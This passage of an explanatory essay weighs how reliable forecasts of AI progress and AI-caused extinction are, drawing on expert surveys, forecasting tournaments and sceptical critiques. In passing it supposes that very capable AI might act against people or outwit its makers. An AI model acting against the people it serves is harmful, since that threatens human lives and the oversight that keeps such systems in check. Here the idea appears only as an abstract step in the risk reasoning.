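Hinton alone refutes the claim that no serious researcher worries about AI causing human extinction. Grace also sees refuting this claim as one use of her survey. The meaning of "possible" still matters, because a researcher who merely can't rule out extinction refutes the claim that every expert has ruled it out, but may not be worried about it.

When the stakes are high, a possibility claim can also justify investigation or precaution, because a cheap measure can be worthwhile at a very low probability. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 trillion. An inquiry that costs $10 million and has a 1% chance of preventing the disaster breaks even if the disaster's probability is

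$10 million / (0.01 × $10 trillion) = 0.01%.

A ban that costs $500 billion and has a 50% chance of preventing the disaster breaks even if the disaster is 10% likely. If a well-informed expert says she can't rule the disaster out, and we think she wouldn't have mentioned a chance below one in 10,000, that is enough to justify the inquiry but not the ban. We don't know whether she would put the risk above 10% or far below it, and we still wouldn't know if a thousand experts said the same thing.

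AI Impacts thinks the right response even to its own survey's percentages is often "urgent more dedicated analysis" of the dangers rather than action based on the exact numbers.

An obvious objection is that this reasoning could justify attention to any imaginable harm. For example, nobody can rule out that a new toothpaste will cause a fatal disease in thirty years. If the imagined death toll is high enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify an inquiry, so anyone could make a neglected danger seem worth investigating by imagining more deaths.

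One reply is to demand a reason. Nobody who understands toothpaste has described how it would cause the disease, or looked for such a mechanism and failed to rule it out. People can invent mechanisms, but others can then check each step and often find one that fails.

Another reply is that a purely imaginary harm usually has an equally imaginary opposite. If the toothpaste might cause an epidemic, it might also prevent one, and without evidence for either we have no reason to ban or promote it. Likewise, someone who wants to stop AI development because AI could kill everyone should explain why that is more likely than AI saving us from some other disaster.

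A third reply is that attention can come in stages. An expert might spend a day on a proposed danger, and a small team might then spend a year on it, but only if the expert finds something. Most imaginary harms would be dropped after the first day.

These replies answer most of the objection. But to choose which dangers get even a day, somebody has to judge that some are more likely than others, which is already a rough estimate of probability. Kent hoped that a bare "possible" would prompt his readers to make contingency plans, but he warned that it might fail if an analyst had already dulled them with many "possibles" that hardly mattered.

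## Judge whether the experts can forecast the outcome

Deciding which dangers deserve attention requires estimating how likely they are, and AI researchers are an obvious group to ask. But a survey can report their beliefs accurately even if those beliefs are wrong. Readers can judge how wrong the forecasts are likely to be by checking how much they change from year to year and how accurate they were in cases whose dates have passed.

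### How far the ESPAI's dates have moved

The table gives the year in which each round's combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

| Round | HLMI | Years away | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The HLMI dates come from Portfolio. Grace and colleagues give 2060 for the 2022 round, a difference that hardly matters here.

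In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, the forecast date for HLMI moved 12 years, from 2059 to 2047. The two dates can't both be within five years of when HLMI arrives, so at least one of them was a poor guide.

This doesn't prove that the 2022 respondents reasoned badly. ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, and people should change their forecasts when something surprises them. Their answers also allowed for surprises. As a group they gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, and the next round moved that date only two years earlier, to 2027. The 50% date is one point in a very wide range, and quoting it alone makes the forecast look more exact than it was.

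The distant date moved much more than the near ones, which is harder to explain. Both rounds asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Respondents in 2023 expected 21 of them sooner and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. Perhaps ChatGPT convinced researchers that the steps after those tasks would be much quicker than they had thought. Or perhaps they never had much basis for a date decades away, so a year of exciting news could move it a long way. The framing effect in the 2023 round gives some support to the second explanation, because the form of the question alone changed the HLMI date by 17 years, more than the date moved between the two rounds.

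A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier soon should move it now, so sound forecasts should be roughly as likely to move later as earlier. The HLMI date has moved earlier all three times. That would happen by chance one time in eight, so it is only a hint that the dates still lag behind the evidence. The date for full automation moved 28 years later, then 66 years earlier. A reader who uses 2042 should expect the next round to change it by several years, and shouldn't be confident about the direction.

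Sarma and colleagues argue that the signal is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This is some reassurance that the survey isn't drifting on its own, and it shows that AI progress surprised the people behind all three methods. But these people read each other's work and saw the same products come out, so their new dates may still share a mistake.

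### Scoring the survey's milestones

HLMI is too far off to check, but the 2023 survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, with about 250 estimates for each. Respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The tasks they expected by 2028 included building a payment-processing website from scratch, producing a song that listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a popular musician, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. Coding systems in 2026 can probably build the website and fine-tune the model, which would mean the researchers' forecasts for those tasks were slightly too late.

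The forecasts for mathematics may be much further off. Respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts, which *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites in discussing the field's future. If enough of these results survive checking by mathematicians, researchers in 2023 placed the theorem milestone roughly two decades too late and were wrong to expect the novel first. A few good proofs wouldn't be enough to show this, though, because the milestone requires AI to prove such theorems routinely and without human help.

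It is also easier to show that one of these forecasts was too late than that it was too early. The survey calls a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". A demonstration before the forecast date shows that the forecast was too late. If the date passes without a demonstration, the task may still have been feasible, since perhaps nobody tried. Anyone who compares the list with the news will therefore find more forecasts that were too late than too early, even if researchers erred equally in both directions.

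There is some evidence of errors the other way. The survey has included 18 tasks since 2016, and respondents in the later rounds gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of them. So researchers six or seven years later thought the 2016 respondents had been too optimistic about most of these tasks. That judgement may be wrong, because the organisers kept every task on the list whether or not they thought a machine could already do it, and some respondents may have given a future date for something that had already happened.

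### What the Forecasting Research Institute found

The institute's forecasts are easier to score because most of them concern published test results. In its 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters made forecasts alone, then in teams, where they tried to persuade each other. One question was when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Systems from two companies did so in July 2025. The institute reported in a 2025 review that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. On average, across that question and three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance of progress as fast as actually occurred, and experts 24.6%.

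Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On the olympiad question, the likelihood ratio between the two groups is 8.6 / 2.3, or 3.7, in the experts' favor. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions would wrongly treat them as separate tests, because one general surprise about language models could have thrown off all four forecasts.

The institute's standing panel, LEAP, has made similar errors. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026, but a model reached 33%.

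In spring 2026 the panel forecast results on a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of the longest software task, in hours of work by a human expert, that the best AI system can complete at least 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly matched the experts', with more than seven months left. Unless METR revises its measurements, the final figure will be at least that high.

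The experts' longer forecast doesn't fit well with their shorter one. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that rate the figure would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. But the median expert gave an eight-hour result a 50% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. They may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, for which there could be good reasons. Or people may be reluctant to extend a steep curve, which would also explain why they keep underestimating progress.

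When these forecasts of AI test results were wrong, they mostly predicted slower progress than occurred. It is reasonable to expect the next forecasts of test scores to be somewhat slow as well. But companies were working hard to pass these tests, and nobody has shown that forecasts of AI's effects on employment, science or the death rate have been too slow in the same way.

### From next year's test scores to extinction

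A miss on next year's test results should change our view of a distant forecast only if people who disagree about the distant future also disagree about next year, and often they don't. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from two groups with very different expectations. The first group thinks AI could transform the world within a decade and perhaps become superintelligent, while the second expects it to spread gradually, like earlier technologies. Yet the co-authors from both groups agree that existing tests will probably saturate by 2028, meaning that systems will score about as high as the tests can measure, and that AI will still fail at some routine tasks in 2029. If both predictions come true, we will have no more reason than before to favor one group's long-term forecast over the other's.

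Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group predicted 2025's results slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI suggests that a crucial disagreement between people with short and long timelines is about how much the world will change as test scores improve, which a forecast of test scores can't settle. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed also agreed in their predictions up to the point when AI systems become autonomous developers of AI, but disagreed about what happens after that.

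Forecasts of extinction are even harder to score. Extinction requires very capable AI, but it also requires that the AI act against people or that people use it to kill, and that nobody stops this in time. Experts who underestimated AI progress in mathematics have shown a weakness in forecasting the first of these steps. If very capable AI arrives sooner than they expected, there will also be less time to prepare, so their errors are a reason to put the risk somewhat higher than they did. Nobody can say how much higher, because we can't tell from their record how well they judge the other steps.

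Waiting to see who is right wouldn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance in the next ten years and another gives it 10%. If humanity survives, the first will have given that outcome 99% and the second 90%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. A reader who trusted them equally at the start should then favor the first by 52 to 48. The second forecaster may still have been right to worry and the world lucky, but there would be no record of that. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

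Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who measures forecasting skill, is trying to get around this. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project he belongs to, in which AI systems forecast disasters of increasing size, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Smaller disasters happen often enough that forecasts of them can be scored, and a forecaster who does well on them may deserve more trust on large ones. The systems estimate a less than 0.5% chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2030, and a less than 5% chance by 2050.

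The approach is sensible, but it depends on large disasters resembling small ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI has so far caused too few deaths to give a reliable trend. Even a reliable trend would describe present systems, while the worry is about future ones. Someone could forecast accidents with today's chatbots very well for ten years without learning anything about a system that can outwit its makers.

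### Why builders may not be good forecasters

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected tens of thousands of testable forecasts over about twenty years from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. The average expert did only a little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists were hardly better in their own field than well-read outsiders. Experts who explained everything by one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. Accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away.

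Harford describes Tetlock's method as tying a forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. In a later tournament sponsored by US intelligence, Tetlock used it to find the superforecasters, volunteers who consistently did far better than others. They practised on many questions, most of which were settled within a year or so, and could learn from their mistakes.

Researchers who build AI get quick feedback too, but on their engineering rather than their long-range forecasts. An engineer finds out within days whether a change to a model's training worked, but she can't yet check her guess about 2045, and she may never have made one before AI Impacts asked. AI progress also depends on things outside her expertise, such as how much investors will spend, whether war will disrupt the supply of chips, and what governments will ban.

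Tetlock's results are a reason to be cautious about AI researchers' forecasts, but they don't settle how accurate those forecasts are. His experts studied politics and economics, where people react to each other and to the forecasts themselves. The next AI model may be easier to predict, particularly for someone who knows what is already working in the lab. In the 2022 tournament, experts were less wrong about AI tests than forecasters with proven general skill, which suggests that such knowledge helps. Grace and colleagues accept that specialists often forecast poorly, but reply that the average of many rough guesses can still be fairly accurate. However, averaging only cancels out errors that go in different directions, and the forecasts of AI tests were mostly wrong in the same direction.

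### Researchers, superforecasters and laboratory staff

The estimates below are for different events and periods, so not all of the differences between them reflect disagreement. The first three are group medians, and the rest are individuals' estimates.

| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
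| ESPAI respondents, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No limit | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because those groups answered the same question. The AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters'. The 95% intervals are wide (0.49% to 10% for the AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters), so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The two sides barely converged, although they had months to exchange arguments and rewards for persuading each other.

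Superforecasters have the best general record, and they tend to ask how often similar things have happened. This works well for elections and wars but less well for a technology that is changing quickly, which may be why their forecasts for the olympiad were so late. They also have a reputational reason to keep estimates of extinction low, since a superforecaster who says 20% may look foolish if nothing happens, but one who says 0.4% won't face criticism if everyone dies.

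Some groups of skilled forecasters are more worried. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) contrasts the tournament with a group of nine forecasters who in 2023 put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%. Their forecast covered an extra century, which explains part of the difference but probably not most of it.

AI researchers know more than superforecasters about how the systems work. They have little to gain from any particular answer in a confidential survey, though people tend to think their own field will matter a great deal. But few of them have any forecasting record.

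Laboratory staff see new systems first, which should make them the best of the three groups at predicting the next year of progress, but they also have the most at stake. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, tells the Irish Times that for some people dire forecasts may be partly a marketing strategy. She adds that "their fortunes and their bunkers" may make executives feel safer than they are, which would bias them towards taking risks. Staff who criticise their employers have less to gain financially, but many want regulation. The three individuals in the table became known because their estimates were alarming, so those estimates can't show what the typical employee thinks.

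Anyone who publishes forecasts benefits if people mainly remember the ones that came true. Harford recalls Roger Babson, an early twentieth-century economic forecaster whose methods didn't work especially well, but who heavily advertised his successful forecasts. When a newspaper introduces someone as the person who foresaw ChatGPT, a reader should ask to see all of that person's predictions.

For questions about what AI will be able to do next year, it seems best to start with laboratory staff and AI researchers, and to look for a record of scored forecasts. For questions about how fast businesses will adopt AI or governments will respond, superforecasters and economists have relevant skills that engineers mostly lack. No group has shown skill at estimating the chance of extinction.

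Groups may also disagree partly because they differ on whether some earlier development will happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study that asked whether AI could soon make six years' worth of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. If the two groups differ mainly over whether AI will reach that point, their forecasts should move closer together once it is clear whether it can.

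### The case against using the numbers at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest sceptical case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a July 2024 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a probability carries no authority by itself. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, readers would ask for evidence, and should ask the same of people who give a probability of extinction from AI.

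A forecaster can usually support a probability in one of three ways. An insurer counts how often similar drivers have crashed, and an astronomer calculates an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. Where neither method is possible, a forecaster can point to a long record of good judgement on similar questions. On this view, a probability of extinction from AI is a guess, because none of these methods works for it. No past cases resemble it closely, no accepted theory predicts how often superintelligent systems would turn on their makers, and nobody can build a record on an event that happens at most once.

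Narayanan and Kapoor add the political argument that a government owes people an explanation they can examine when it restricts what they may do. A forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't such an explanation if the forecaster can't say where the number came from.

They reposted the essay in 2026 because such estimates were influencing politics more than ever. In their new introduction, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that the estimates "are not the result of a validated model or method". They claim only that forecasters have no special knowledge or tested method for estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and they don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises LEAP and calls it extremely valuable.

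They seem to be right about that. Nothing in the ESPAI, the tournament or the laboratory estimates shows that anyone can tell a 1% chance of extinction from a 10% chance. Grace largely agrees about the quality of the numbers. She and her colleagues write that there are "no established methods" for making such judgements well. She replies, as she does when defending the survey itself, that policy rests on guesses anyway, and she wants these guesses treated as rough.

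This reply is strongest against the idea that a government can avoid the problem by ignoring the estimates. A government that declines to pay for a costly precaution is acting as if the risk were too small to justify it, whether or not anyone writes down a figure. Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on the newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. He asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictive policies would be likely to increase the risk if forecasts are so unreliable. He concluded only that uncertainty counts against confidence on both sides, not that governments should restrict AI.

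*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that probabilities also make people accountable, since readers can track who has been right about AI progress. That is true of forecasts of progress but, as the earlier arithmetic showed, hardly applies to forecasts of extinction.

The same test applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecasts. *At a glance* mentions that they are expanding their view of AI as a normal technology into a book, so they too have an interest in being right. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of their predictions about AI's abilities at forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. If so, they have less authority as forecasters of AI progress, but their argument about extinction is no weaker, because it doesn't depend on their forecasting record.

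Both sides can accept a more limited use of the numbers. Englander favors policies that make sense across a range of estimates. Sarma and colleagues want planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as defense planners prepare for an invasion even when they can't agree how likely it is. The estimates are good enough to justify cheap measures, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities, but too rough to settle whether to ban AI development for a long time. Anyone who proposes such a ban, or calls it absurd, needs to give reasons that others can examine.

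### When the experts disagree this much

Richard Hanania starts from the sensible rule that non-experts can generally trust experts when they agree. Experts disagree about the risk from AI, and Hanania asks what a non-expert should do with the wide spread of answers in the 2024 survey. His post was sponsored by Mechanize, a company with a founder who has publicly predicted that advanced AI will take decades, but the figures he cites come from the survey.

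The spread of answers limits how accurate the typical respondent can be. If the best estimate given current knowledge is above 5%, the quarter who said 1% or less are too low by a factor of more than five. If it is below 5%, the quarter who said 25% or more are too high by a factor of more than five. So whatever the best estimate is, at least a quarter of respondents are off by a factor of five or more, and adopting the number of one AI researcher picked at random is a large risk.

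Svenska Dagbladet found the same division in a smaller poll, which asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk at 60–80%, others thought it low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said too little is known to give an estimate. More information may not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

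Véliz takes this as a sign that "we are clueless" and that we can learn little about the world from the predictions. But she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, which would be hard to judge if we were clueless.

Deep disagreement among experts makes any single figure hard to trust, but it doesn't justify acting as if the risk were zero. Suppose a reader thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the most worried quarter of researchers, who put the risk at 25% or more, are right. That alone gives her a probability of at least 2.5%. To get below 0.1%, she would need to be more than 99.6% sure that they are wrong, which is hard to justify when so many people in the field disagree with her.

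A weakness of this reasoning is that a group can gain influence by stating extreme numbers. If the worried quarter had said 90%, the same reader would estimate 9% without having heard a new argument. She therefore has to judge whether those people have reasons that others in the field take seriously, which is easier than judging whether the right number is 2% or 20%.

A reader commented on Hanania's post that some forecasters who give a low probability of disaster may expect governments to regulate AI before it becomes dangerous. A politician who cites their estimate as a reason not to regulate would then be removing one of the reasons it was low. Williams avoided this ambiguity by giving his 70% on the assumption that nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. If surveys asked for one probability with strong regulation and another without it, readers could see how much of the disagreement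 is about the technology and how much is about politics.
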